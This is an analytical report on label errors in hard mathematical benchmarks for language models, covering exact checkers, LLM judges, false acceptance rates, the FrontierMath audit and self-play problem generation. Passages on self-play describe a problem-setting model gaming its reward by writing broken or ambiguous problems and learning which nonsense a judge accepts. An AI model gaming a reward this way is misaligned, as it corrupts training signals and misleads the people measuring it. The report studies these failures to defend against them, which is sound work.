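# Certified and Judged Labels for Hard Mathematical Problems

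## What has to be checked: the problem, its answer and the response

A mathematical benchmark for language models is a collection of problems with a procedure for marking responses. Most benchmarks include an answer to each problem. The model receives only the problem and writes a response, usually some working followed by a final result. A program, a person or another language model marks the response correct or incorrect, and the model's score is the share of its responses marked correct. Researchers use these scores to compare models, and developers use the same kind of problems and marking procedure in training, where they reward the model for correct responses.

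Marking differs considerably from test to test. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run Python programs, but it must submit a Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A correct value earns one point and a wrong or missing value earns none, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

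In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on problems from new mathematics competitions soon after each competition takes place, so that the models cannot have been trained on them. They ask for the final answer in a marked box. A parser converts the answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, and SymPy tests whether it equals the stored answer. For olympiad problems that ask for a proof, two human graders read each proof independently and award points under a marking scheme.

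### The validity label and the grading label

Comparing a response with a stored answer only makes sense if the stored answer is correct, so a test needs two kinds of label. The *validity label* is the statement that a problem is well posed and that its *reference answer* (the answer stored with it) is correct. The *grading label* is the statement that a particular response is correct or incorrect.

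A small problem shows how the two can fail separately. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write new problems. One of these problems is to find how many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares. We can factor 10! as 2⁸ · 3⁴ · 5² · 7, and a square needs an even exponent on every prime. That leaves five choices for the power of 2, three for the power of 3, two for the power of 5 and one for the power of 7, so the answer is 5 · 3 · 2 · 1 = 30.

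Suppose a test's stored answer is 30, and a model ends its response with "5 · 3 · 2". A marking program that only compares strings will reject this correct answer, so the grading label will be wrong even though the validity label is right.

Now suppose that the problem's author forgot the prime 5, stored 15, and entered the problem as valid. The validity label is then wrong. A model that answers 12 gets no point, and that grading label is right. But a model that answers 30 has solved the problem and gets no point either, even though the comparison with 15 worked correctly.

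A problem can also be invalid even when the arithmetic is correct. If a typesetting error turns 123₅ into "the base-5 number 1235", the problem has no answer, because base 5 has no digit 5. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the page for an earlier version of the set's hardest part, records real examples of both failures. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one problem and in the statement of another.

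### Exact checkers and judges

Something has to supply each label. An *exact checker* is a program that accepts or rejects by a fixed computation. Lai and colleagues use one for indefinite integrals, where the problem is a function *f* and the reference answer is a function *F* whose derivative should be *f*. One of their generated problems is

$$\int \frac{e^x(2x+1)-1}{2\sqrt{x}}\,dx .$$

Finding the answer, √*x* (*eˣ* − 1), takes some insight, but SymPy checks it mechanically by differentiating it and comparing the result with the integrand. The same computation could grade a model's response, including an equally correct one that differs from the reference answer by a constant.

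A *judge* is a language model asked to decide whether a problem, an answer or a proof is correct. Lai and colleagues use one for general mathematics, where no single computation can check every problem. A program with fixed rules first removes malformed items, such as those with no final answer or with several. The judge then checks the problem, the answer, and whether the answer belongs to that problem. Judges vary widely in the resources they use. A *lightweight judge* is small or cheap and gives its verdict in one short pass, without tools or expert review. A builder can instead let a large model run code and work for a long time, and have a mathematician read the result.

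A *certified label* is backed by an exact checker, and a *judged label* rests on a judge's verdict. Certification covers only what the checker computes. For example, differentiating *F* establishes that it is an antiderivative of the *f* in the program, which may still differ from the *f* printed in the problem.

Researchers tend to use "verifier" for both the program and the model. Lai and colleagues call SymPy a "hard verifier" and a language model a "soft verifier", while other writers drop the adjective. The shared term is misleading because it suggests a guarantee that only the program comes close to giving. In this report, "exact checker" always means the program and "judge" always means the model, whatever term a source uses.

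Two rates describe how well either of them works. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of right items it passes, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong items it passes. An item may be a response, or a problem together with its reference answer. A judge that passes 96 of 100 right items and 7 of 100 wrong ones has a true acceptance rate of 96% and a false acceptance rate of 7%. Both rates are needed, because a judge that passes everything has a perfect true acceptance rate.

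Exact checkers can also make mistakes. Lai and colleagues describe theirs as nearly 100% reliable, but a symbolic program can fail to identify two complicated expressions as equal and so reject a correct item. Balunovic and colleagues worry about errors in their parser because a competition may have only 30 problems, so one misread answer changes a single run's score by more than three percentage points. They therefore run a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, alongside the parser, and a person checks the response whenever the two disagree.

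### Two meanings of "non-deterministic"

The phrase "non-deterministic answer" causes a good deal of confusion, because it can refer to the problem or to the marking.

For some problems, no single stored answer can settle whether every response is correct. This report says that such a problem has an *answer without a fixed key*. Problems that ask for a proof are of this kind, since two correct proofs of a theorem may have almost no lines in common. So are problems that ask for an estimate, or for an object when many objects would do. First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians pose questions from their own research, consists of problems that ask for proofs. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems in the challenge's second batch right.

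In marking, the phrase means that the verdict on the same response changes between runs. Language models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so a model acting as judge may pass a proof on one run and fail it on the next.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose a problem asks for a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) that contains no triangle and whose points cannot be coloured with three colours so that joined points always differ. Infinitely many graphs qualify. The smallest has 11 points, and for a graph of that size a program can check all 165 triples of points and all 177,147 colourings, and reach the same verdict every time. A graph submitted in this way is a *witness*, a concrete object whose required properties a program can test. The divisor problem, by contrast, has only one answer, 30, but a judge that has to decide whether "5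 · 3 · 2" counts may give different verdicts on different runs. A problem said to have "non-deterministic answers" therefore does not necessarily need a judge, and may only need a better program.

### Difficulty as solver failure

Solvers, the models that attempt the problems, also vary from run to run, so Balunovic and colleagues average over four responses to each problem. The *solver pass rate* is the share of a solver's sampled attempts at a problem that are marked correct. Test builders take a low rate to mean that the problem is hard.

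This is easily confused with another common measure, pass@N, which credits a model with a problem if at least one of N attempts succeeds. Epoch AI analyzed competition problems by difficulty, including the four hardest from the 2025 AIME, an American qualifying competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average pass rate of 69% on those four, or 11 correct attempts out of 16. It solved each problem at least once, so its pass@4 was 100%, and the gap between the two scores reflects inconsistency more than an inability to solve the problems.

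Single attempts can also mislead because a model may solve different problems on each run, even when its score stays the same. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of models from 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, so it solved only four of them both times.

A problem's difficulty can be rated by experts or measured by how often models fail to solve it. FrontierMath uses expert ratings, with tiers that run from hard undergraduate and olympiad problems up to Tier 4, whose problems come from research projects lasting some weeks. But expert time is expensive, and a problem that is hard for a mathematician may be easy for a model that can run code. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports a remark by Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, that AI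 systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this time the solution was close to Pantone's own. A pass rate reflects such shortcuts automatically, and a program can compute it cheaply for thousands of new problems, more than any panel of experts could rate.

That makes it tempting as a training signal. In self-play, one model (the setter) writes problems, another tries to solve them, and the setter earns more when the solver fails more. Lai and colleagues point out the flaw. A broken problem defeats every solver, so the setter can collect the highest reward by writing nonsense. The divisor problem with 15 as its stored answer would do very well under this scheme: the better the solver, the closer its pass rate to zero. Their remedy is to let failure count only after a validity check. For a problem *x* with reference answer *y*\*, the setter's reward is

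$$R(x,y^*) = \mathbf{1}[V(x,y^*)=1]\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{Acc}(x,y^*)\bigr),$$

where Acc is the solver pass rate and the first factor equals 1 if the checker or judge *V* accepts the pair and 0 if it does not. A problem that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75 if *V* accepts it and nothing otherwise. How much protection this gives depends on the false acceptance rate of *V*.

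### Why the problems keep getting harder

Builders need hard problems, even though anyone can check the answers to easy ones, because a test stops distinguishing between models once the best of them get nearly everything right. This is called saturation. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, was released in 2021, and GPT-4 scored 92% on it a little over two years later, according to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. MATH, a set of 12,500 harder problems from high-school competitions, also appeared in 2021. The best models scored about 5% on it then, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in 2024. Training also needs harder problems, since a solver has little left to learn from those it always solves.

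Models' scores have risen even faster on sets written by experts. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of it. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in 2025, and the top score on that tier was about 5% in July of that year. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4 in Epoch AI's tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Those last two scores are for the second version of the set, which Epoch AI released that month after finding errors in many of the original problems.

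In September Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated because, according to Sina's account, every problem had been solved by at least one model on at least one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had by then scored 97.6%. That corresponds to 40 of 41 problems, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the size of the tier as 43 problems and leaves the two public ones out of the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol then met the stricter measure of one model solving every scored problem in a single run, scoring 100% in a run that Epoch AI began on 29 September 2026, according to the copy of Epoch AI's data in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

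Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and the four other models in the first round solved none. Epoch AI considered written proofs too laborious to check at that scale, so a model must submit its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Because an open problem has no reference answer to store, the validity label consists only of the claim that the Lean statement matches the problem Erdős posed. An AI system wrote that statement for 18 of the 68 problems.

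## How much label error a hard problem set can tolerate

Suppose a builder collects a thousand problems, runs several strong models many times on each, and keeps the problems that no model solves. The divisor problem with 15 stored as its answer will be among them, however many attempts the models get. As models improve, they solve more of the valid problems, so broken ones make up a growing share of those left unsolved. Selecting for difficulty therefore also selects for errors, and simple algebra gives the size of the effect.

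### The invalid share of the unsolved problems

Call a problem together with its reference answer a pair. Let *e* be the share of invalid pairs in the pool, and let *h* be the share of valid pairs that no attempt solves. Assume for now that no response ever matches the reference answer of an invalid pair. The unsolved pile then holds all the invalid pairs, which make up a share *e* of the pool, and the hard valid ones, which make up (1 − *e*)*h*. The invalid share of the pile is

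$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)h}.$$

In a set of 1,000 pairs with *e* = 5%, 50 are invalid and 950 are valid. If *h* is 20%, 190 valid pairs remain unsolved, and the 50 invalid pairs make up 21% of the unsolved set. If *h* is 5%, about 48 valid pairs remain unsolved, and the invalid share is 51%. If *h* is 1%, fewer than ten valid pairs remain unsolved, and 84% of the problems that appear hardest are invalid.

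| Invalid share of the pool (*e*) | *h* = 20% | *h* = 5% | *h* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

Along each row, the pool stays the same and only the solvers improve. Once *h* has fallen to about the size of *e*, half of the unsolved problems are invalid. A builder who wants at most one in ten of the unsolved problems to be invalid can tolerate an *e* of about *h*/9. That is 2.2% when *h* is 20%, and 0.11%, or one bad pair in 900, when *h* is 1%.

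Researchers can measure this effect directly in image classification, because people have twice relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on these images and counted the wrong labels among the ones they failed. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The figure was 28% among the images that a single ResNet-50 (a common mid-sized network) failed, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers failed. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4.

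Only 11% of those last remaining images were the kind a builder wants, correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything actually present. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the stored label, a common way to find label errors. Among the same number of lowest-ranked images, 58% had wrong labels. Selecting the images that every model fails therefore finds label errors about as well as a method designed to find them, but the builder then publishes those images with their wrong labels.

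Filtering a pool with few label errors for hard items can still leave a set with a large share of wrong labels, if few of the correctly labeled items are hard. In CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, under 1% of the test labels are wrong, but the best classifier Guo tried missed only 0.8% of the images. One of the strictest filters left 13 images, and seven of them had wrong labels.

The assumption that nobody ever matches an invalid reference answer needs qualifying. If a share *s* of the invalid pairs stays unsolved, the formula becomes *es*/(*es* + (1 − *e*)*h*). For ImageNet, Guo's counts imply that none of the 66 classifiers matched the label on only about 21% of the wrongly labelled images, against under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Setting *s* to 1 would have predicted an invalid share of 88% among the unsolved images instead of 61%. Classifiers often reproduce a wrong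 label because they have learned from labels with the same kinds of mistake and have only 1,000 classes to choose from.

In mathematics, *s* should be much closer to 1 when the answer is a large number, because two people who make different mistakes in a long computation will seldom arrive at the same nine-digit integer. *s* will be lower for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where a model can easily match a wrong key by accident, and for problems with a tempting error that the problem's author and the model both make.

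Ambiguous questions are also overrepresented among those that models fail. Guo ran six models on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers per question, and called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all questions in the sample and 66% of those that all six models failed. Mathematical problems with two defensible readings would presumably also be overrepresented among failures, since a model is marked wrong whenever it chooses the reading that the official answer doesn't use.

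Selecting items that models fail on does not have to ruin a set if somebody checks the labels afterwards. Guo tested 36 other models on 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed on, and the models scored 22%. On the 444 images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class, they scored 44%. The verified images were still hard, but much less so than the raw score suggested. ImageNet-A, a published set of images that defeated a ResNet-50, had wrong labels on about 10% of the images that Guo's annotator could decide, no more than ImageNet itself. This may be because its builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects after the filtering.

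### How good a judge has to be

A builder who cannot afford to have people check every survivor may use a judge instead. Let the judge have true acceptance rate *t* and false acceptance rate *f*. It passes a share *ef* of the pool that is invalid and a share (1 − *e*)*th* that is valid and unsolved, so the invalid share of the accepted, unsolved pairs is

$$\frac{ef}{ef+(1-e)th}.$$

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 pairs, 30% of them are invalid, and the judge has *t* = 90% and *f* = 10%. The judge passes 300 of the 3,000 invalid pairs. If *h* is 5%, the 7,000 valid pairs include 350 that no attempt solves, and the judge passes 315 of those. The finished set has 615 problems, of which 300, or 49%, are invalid.

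To hold the invalid share to a chosen level *r*, the false acceptance rate can be at most

$$f=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}\cdot th .$$

For *r* = 10% and the other numbers as before, the permitted *f* is 1.2%. It shrinks in proportion to *h*, so at *h* = 1% it is 0.23%. Raising *t* helps much less, since even a judge that passed every valid pair would need an *f* no higher than about 1.3% at *h* = 5%. A builder who wants harder problems from the same generator therefore needs a judge whose *f* falls as fast as hard valid problems become rarer.

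The arithmetic also applies to Lai and colleagues' problem-setting model, which is rewarded when the solver fails on a pair that passes the check. An invalid pair earns an average reward of *f*, since the solver always fails it. A valid pair earns *t* times the solver's failure rate. With *f* = 10% and *t* = 90%, a nonsense problem earns as much on average as a valid problem that the solver gets right 89% of the time. That reward is low, but the setter can raise its own *f* by learning which kinds of nonsense the judge passes.

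The formula applies one *t* to all valid pairs and one *f* to all invalid ones, which assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of difficulty. For mathematics, this assumption almost certainly makes the judge look more reliable than it is. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers will reject the valid pairs that are too hard for it, which are the ones the builder wants. A judge that reads the solution instead may fail to follow a long argument and pass a false step. If *t* drops to 50% on the hard pairs, the invalid share in the example rises from 49% to 63%. If *f* also doubles to 20%, it rises to 77%.

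Guo's experiments with two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, give some idea of how much the rates can vary. Guo counted a label as rejected only if both judges called it wrong. Under this rule, the judges accepted 53% of the wrong labels on random ImageNet images and 32% on images that classifiers get wrong. The false acceptance rate was lower on the hard images, perhaps because their wrong labels were more plainly wrong, but the true acceptance rate also fell, from about 97% to just under 90%. On the sample from ImageNet-A, the judges caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found. People had already removed the unclear pictures from that set, so the remaining mistakes were probably less obvious. An *f* measured on a raw pool may be a poor guide to how the same judge performs on a pool that someone has already cleaned.

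Errors can also recur across related problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that faulty reasoning in GSM8K and faulty keys in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of one item. A judge that misses the flaw in one variant will probably miss it in the rest. So even if the average *f* is quite accurate, a particular set may contain far more or far fewer broken problems than *f* predicts.

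### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath had these errors despite its expert authors and exact grading. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath*, the announcement of the set, that more than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. Other experts reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A guess was meant to have less than a 1% chance of being right. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction.

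Besiroglu and colleagues called that rate comparable to ImageNet's. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found wrong labels on about 6% of ImageNet's validation images by having people check only the images an algorithm flagged. The later relabelling of every image, which Guo used, puts the figure at 11.1%. The first estimates for both sets came from partial checks and were too low.

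The low estimate mattered when Epoch AI tried to work out how much of FrontierMath was beyond the models of the day. Together, models had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the limit for those models at about 70%, which left 30% to explain. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, including some in the answer key or the verification script. To be conservative, it allowed 10% for errors and concluded that 20% of the problems were likely out of reach.

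In January 2026, besides the two faulty Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI found a mistake in the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed. One of the Tier 4 problems had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI re-marked old responses and credited five models, all versions of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 Pro. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI had to run the models again, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Those two had also solved the problem with the faulty grader. Tier 4 has 48 scored problems, so the two faults had lowered the strongest models' scores by about four percentage points.

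Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. In the second version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, and left 338 in the set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings of models stayed similar.

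The two parts of the set had similar error rates, 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4, but Epoch AI could repair a smaller share of the flawed problems in Tier 4. It removed 14% of the problems in that tier, compared with less than 2% in Tiers 1–3. Fixing a gap in a problem that came out of weeks of research may take the author weeks more, whereas a mistake in an undergraduate-level calculation is easy to correct.

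These figures bear on the claim that 20% of the problems were out of reach. Models had failed to solve 43% of the set. If 10% of the set was faulty and models had solved none of the faulty problems, errors accounted for about a quarter of the failures. If 42% was faulty, then by the same reasoning errors accounted for nearly all of them. That is an upper limit, because models may have matched the stored answers to some faulty problems, and we can't tell from the counts which problems they solved. But even if only half of the faulty problems were among the unsolved, those would make up 21% of the set, which is about half of the failures and twice the allowance that Epoch AI had thought conservative.

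Second reviewers found errors in 5% of problems, but a later review led to changes in 42%. The size of the subsample may partly explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days, and a reviewer who reads a solution and finds it convincing has not repeated that work. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems independently. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the stored one, the reviewer knows which problem to recheck.

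The grading of responses was exact throughout and, apart from occasional faults like the one in January, correct. But the grading program could not detect a wrong reference answer. An exact checker certifies a grading label only relative to the reference answer, and FrontierMath's reference answers rested on people's judgement.

### What errors do to a score

Invalid pairs lower every score. If the grader is exact and no model matches a wrong reference answer, a model with true accuracy *a* on valid problems scores (1 − *e*)*a*, and even a perfect model cannot exceed 1 − *e*. At an error rate of *e* = 42%, that ceiling is 58%. Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, would have scored about 50% on a set with that many fatal flaws, and about 85% of its apparent failures would have come from invalid pairs. A weak model with a true accuracy of 2% would have lost less than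 one percentage point. An error rate that has little visible effect when a benchmark is new can therefore account for most of the measured failures a year or two later, as models improve.

Errors in grading distort the score in both directions. On a set without invalid pairs, a grader with acceptance rates *t* and *f* gives a model of true accuracy *a* the observed score

$$at+(1-a)f=f+a(t-f).$$

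A model that gets everything wrong scores *f*, and a perfect model scores *t*. With *t* = 90% and *f* = 10%, scores range from 10% to 90% instead of from 0 to 100%. A true gap of five points between two models appears as four, and separating them with the same confidence takes roughly one and a half times as many problems. If the builder knows *t* and *f*, solving the equation for *a* gives a corrected score, but its accuracy depends on how well the two rates were estimated.

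The damage is worst when correct responses are rare. The share of accepted responses that are really correct is

$$\frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses (*t*) and 10% of incorrect ones (*f*), and it grades a model whose true accuracy is 2%, roughly what the leading models first scored on FrontierMath. Out of 1,000 responses, it would accept 18 of the 20 correct ones and 98 of the 980 incorrect ones. The published score would be 11.6%, and only about 16% of the accepted responses would be correct. For 90% of accepted responses to be correct at the same true accuracy, *f* would have to be 0.2%.

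In training, the same judge would give about five-sixths of its rewards to wrong responses. Some of this noise may matter less in training than in a test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* argues that pairs of nearly equivalent answers, though poor benchmark items, may still serve as preference-training data because the noise averages out over many examples. That reasoning applies to errors with no consistent direction. If a judge regularly accepts the same kind of bad argument, training will teach the model to produce it.

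### When rankings survive

The observed score *f* + *a*(*t* − *f*) rises with *a* whenever *t* is greater than *f*. So if the grader treats all models alike, its errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their expected order. The order can change when the rates depend on the model. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 50% and model B 54%, and a judge passes 90% of the correct responses from each. If it also passes 10% of the wrong responses from each, A scores 50% and B 53%. But if A writes fluently and confidently when it is wrong, the judge might pass 15% of its wrong responses and only 5% of B's. A then scores 52.5% and B 50.9%, so the weaker model ranks higher. The same bias applies to every problem, so adding problems doesn't correct the order and makes it look better established.

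The same distinction explains why the order of models on FrontierMath hardly moved when Epoch AI changed two problems in five. If the recorded nine-digit answer to a problem is wrong, every model fails it, so each loses about the same proportion of its true score. The losses would be unequal if the errors were concentrated in, say, algebraic geometry and one model were especially strong there. They would also be unequal if the builder had kept only the problems that one model failed, since that model would be at a disadvantage the others didn't share.

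Rankings are less reliable when some models reproduce the label errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. Correcting the errors in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 left the rankings unchanged. But on the wrongly labelled images, larger networks predicted the original wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. The larger networks had learned the systematic labelling mistakes, and the original scoring counted those answers as correct.

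The researchers then gradually raised the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set. On ImageNet with corrected labels, an increase of 6% was enough for the small ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, an increase of 5% reversed a similar pair. Filtering for difficulty raises the share of bad labels too, though a filter that keeps only the items every model fails also removes the wrong labels that the larger networks reproduce. The equivalent in mathematics would be a wrong answer in a published source that some models have seen in training. FrontierMath's problems were new and unpublished, which made that much less likely.

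Guo's results on ImageNet-Hard fall in between. This published set contains images that a strong classifier misclassified at all 324 zoom settings. For 32% of its images from ImageNet, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct. Guo re-ranked 103 models, accepting only the classes that people had found in each image, and the new ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.93 with the original. A τ of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0.93 means that between 3% and 4% of all pairs of models swapped order. Models in the top ten moved by at most two positions. This agreement is close enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to tell which of two close rivals is ahead.

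The best model's score rose by only one point under this correction, because it gained credit on some images and lost it on others where it had matched a wrong label. Comparisons between groups of models were less stable. Guo compared the accuracy of 22 image–text models on ImageNet-Hard with the accuracy predicted from their ordinary ImageNet scores. The models did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels, but 2.1 points better with corrected labels for the whole benchmark. However, many of those corrections came from judges. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the models still did worse than predicted, by 8.4 points with the corrected labels compared with 12.5 with the original ones.

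## Producing harder problems whose answers can be trusted

The harder a problem set is, the fewer invalid problem-answer pairs are acceptable. Nobody can recheck thousands of machine-written problems by hand, so the process that generates them has to keep invalid pairs rare. Plain self-play makes them more common because it rewards the setter most for broken problems that no solver can solve.

### Why a better reward is not enough

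The simplest fix is to give the setter no reward when every attempt fails. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for self-play on programming tasks and formal proofs, which is one minus the solver's pass rate when some attempts succeed and some fail, and zero otherwise. Under this rule, the divisor problem with 15 as its stored answer earns no reward if every attempt gives 30. But a valid problem that is slightly too hard for the solver earns no reward either. An ambiguous problem can still earn a high reward, since some attempts will happen to use the reading the setter intended.

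*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested whether the choice of reward alone could keep self-play stable. One model with 4 billion parameters was both the setter, which wrote a short Python function and an input, and the solver, which predicted what the function would print. An optional filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and printed the same output both times it was run.

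Before training, the model predicted 14% of outputs correctly on a held-out test. With the filter, accuracy reached 67% to 71% under all three combinations of rewards tried. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tried, even when both rewards came from the program's real output. In those runs the setter wrote programs whose output depended on random hashing, on how Python displays decimals or on side effects, so the solver had no stable answer to learn. Pu and colleagues then replaced Python with a toy language in which every expression has exactly one integer value. Without a filter, a solver rewarded for matching the real output then stayed near its starting accuracy, because the setter could no longer write an ambiguous problem.

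They also made the Python filter leak by admitting each failing program with a fixed probability, which set the false acceptance rate directly. In these runs, the solver's reward came from agreement among its own answers. A 5% leak barely changed test accuracy, but the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy on the training problems grew from 16 points to 44. The test score gave little warning of the collapse, since it was still 65% at a 20% leak but 0.4% at a 40% leak. Even a 5% leak was not reliably safe. A run that switched to it after 150 steps without a leak had dropped to 42% by step 450, compared with 67% with the strict filter.

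These thresholds come from one small model and one kind of task, and may not apply to mathematics. If anything, they are too favorable to a judge, because the leak let in bad programs at random, so the setter had no pattern to exploit.

### When a majority vote supplies the answer

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without a reference answer from the setter. The setter writes only a question. The solver answers it ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the reference. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the setter earns

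$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half the answers agree and falls to zero when all of them do. From 8,000 candidate questions, the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and it trains the solver to reproduce the majority answer.

The lower cutoff removes some invalid problems along with the hardest ones, because widely scattered answers often mean that a question is ambiguous or has no answer. Switching the filter off lowered the trained model's scores by 1.7 points on mathematics benchmarks and 4.5 points on general ones.

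However, if every attempt at a valid problem is wrong, the method cannot keep the problem with its correct answer, because the reference is always one of the solver's own answers. The filter drops the problem if the ten wrong answers all differ, since agreement is then one in ten, but keeps it with a wrong reference if enough of them match.

The stored answer may be wrong even when some attempts are correct. Suppose that in ten attempts at the divisor problem, the solver omits the prime 5 and answers 15 five times, gives the correct answer of 30 three times, and gives two other numbers. The setter earns the maximum reward, and the system stores 15 as the answer. Training then teaches the solver that 30 is wrong.

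Huang and colleagues measured how often the majority answer was right by sampling 200 questions after each of three rounds and comparing the majority answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions became harder over these rounds, since the accuracy of one fixed solver fell from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third. The researchers treated GPT-4o's answers as correct, so some of the mismatches may be its own mistakes, probably more of them on the later, harder questions. Still, a decline in the majority's accuracy is expected, because a majority vote is least reliable on the problems that the solver finds hardest.

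Training on these labels still raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues call the declining accuracy of the labels a potential bottleneck, but they don't establish that wrong labels caused the fall.

### Checking the pair before measuring difficulty

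Lai and colleagues instead have the setter write the reference answer along with the problem, and they check the pair before taking the solver's failures into account. The setter and the solver both start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and the setter first imitates a few examples that a larger model wrote. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The setter receives a seed problem and writes a new problem with its answer.
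2. The exact checker or judge accepts or rejects the pair.
3. For each accepted pair, a frozen copy of the solver makes ten attempts, and the setter's reward is the share that fail.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm compares eight outputs written from the same seed and makes the better-paid ones more likely.
5. Once the setter has finished training, the system pools the accepted problems, removes duplicates and measures the pass rates again. It trains the solver on those that succeed in 10% to 90% of attempts, together with some auxiliary problems.

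Lai and colleagues ran three rounds for indefinite integrals and one for general mathematics. Each integral round after the first started from the previous round's models and a larger stock of seeds.

#### An integral by hand

To create an integration problem, the setter modifies a seed function, differentiates the result, and presents the derivative as the function to integrate. SymPy then checks that both expressions are well formed and repeats the differentiation.

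One of the published examples starts from the seed −1/*x*. Take *x* to be positive, and multiply the seed by sin(ln *x*) to get *F*(*x*) = −sin(ln *x*)/*x*. The product rule gives

$$F'(x)=-\frac{\cos(\ln x)}{x}\cdot\frac1x+\frac{\sin(\ln x)}{x^2}=\frac{\sin(\ln x)-\cos(\ln x)}{x^2}.$$

The setter poses the integral of the right-hand side. A solver, who has not seen *F*, has to find a way back. Substituting *u* = ln *x*, so that *x* = *eᵘ* and *dx* = *eᵘ du*, turns the problem into

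$$\int e^{-u}(\sin u-\cos u)\,du=-e^{-u}\sin u+C,$$

and replacing *u* by ln *x* recovers −sin(ln *x*)/*x* + *C*. The solver needs the right substitution and then either integration by parts or a good eye for derivatives. The checker needs one differentiation. If the setter had lost the minus sign in front of the cosine, the comparison would have failed and the pair would have earned nothing.

#### What the setter learned

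The setter learned to write valid problems first and hard ones later. At the start of the first round, 30.6% of its integrals were valid, and the solver's pass rate on the valid ones was 36.2%. After 50 steps, validity had risen to 65.2%, but the valid problems were slightly easier, with a pass rate of 42.0%. By step 200, validity was 75.5% and the pass rate had fallen to 17.6%.

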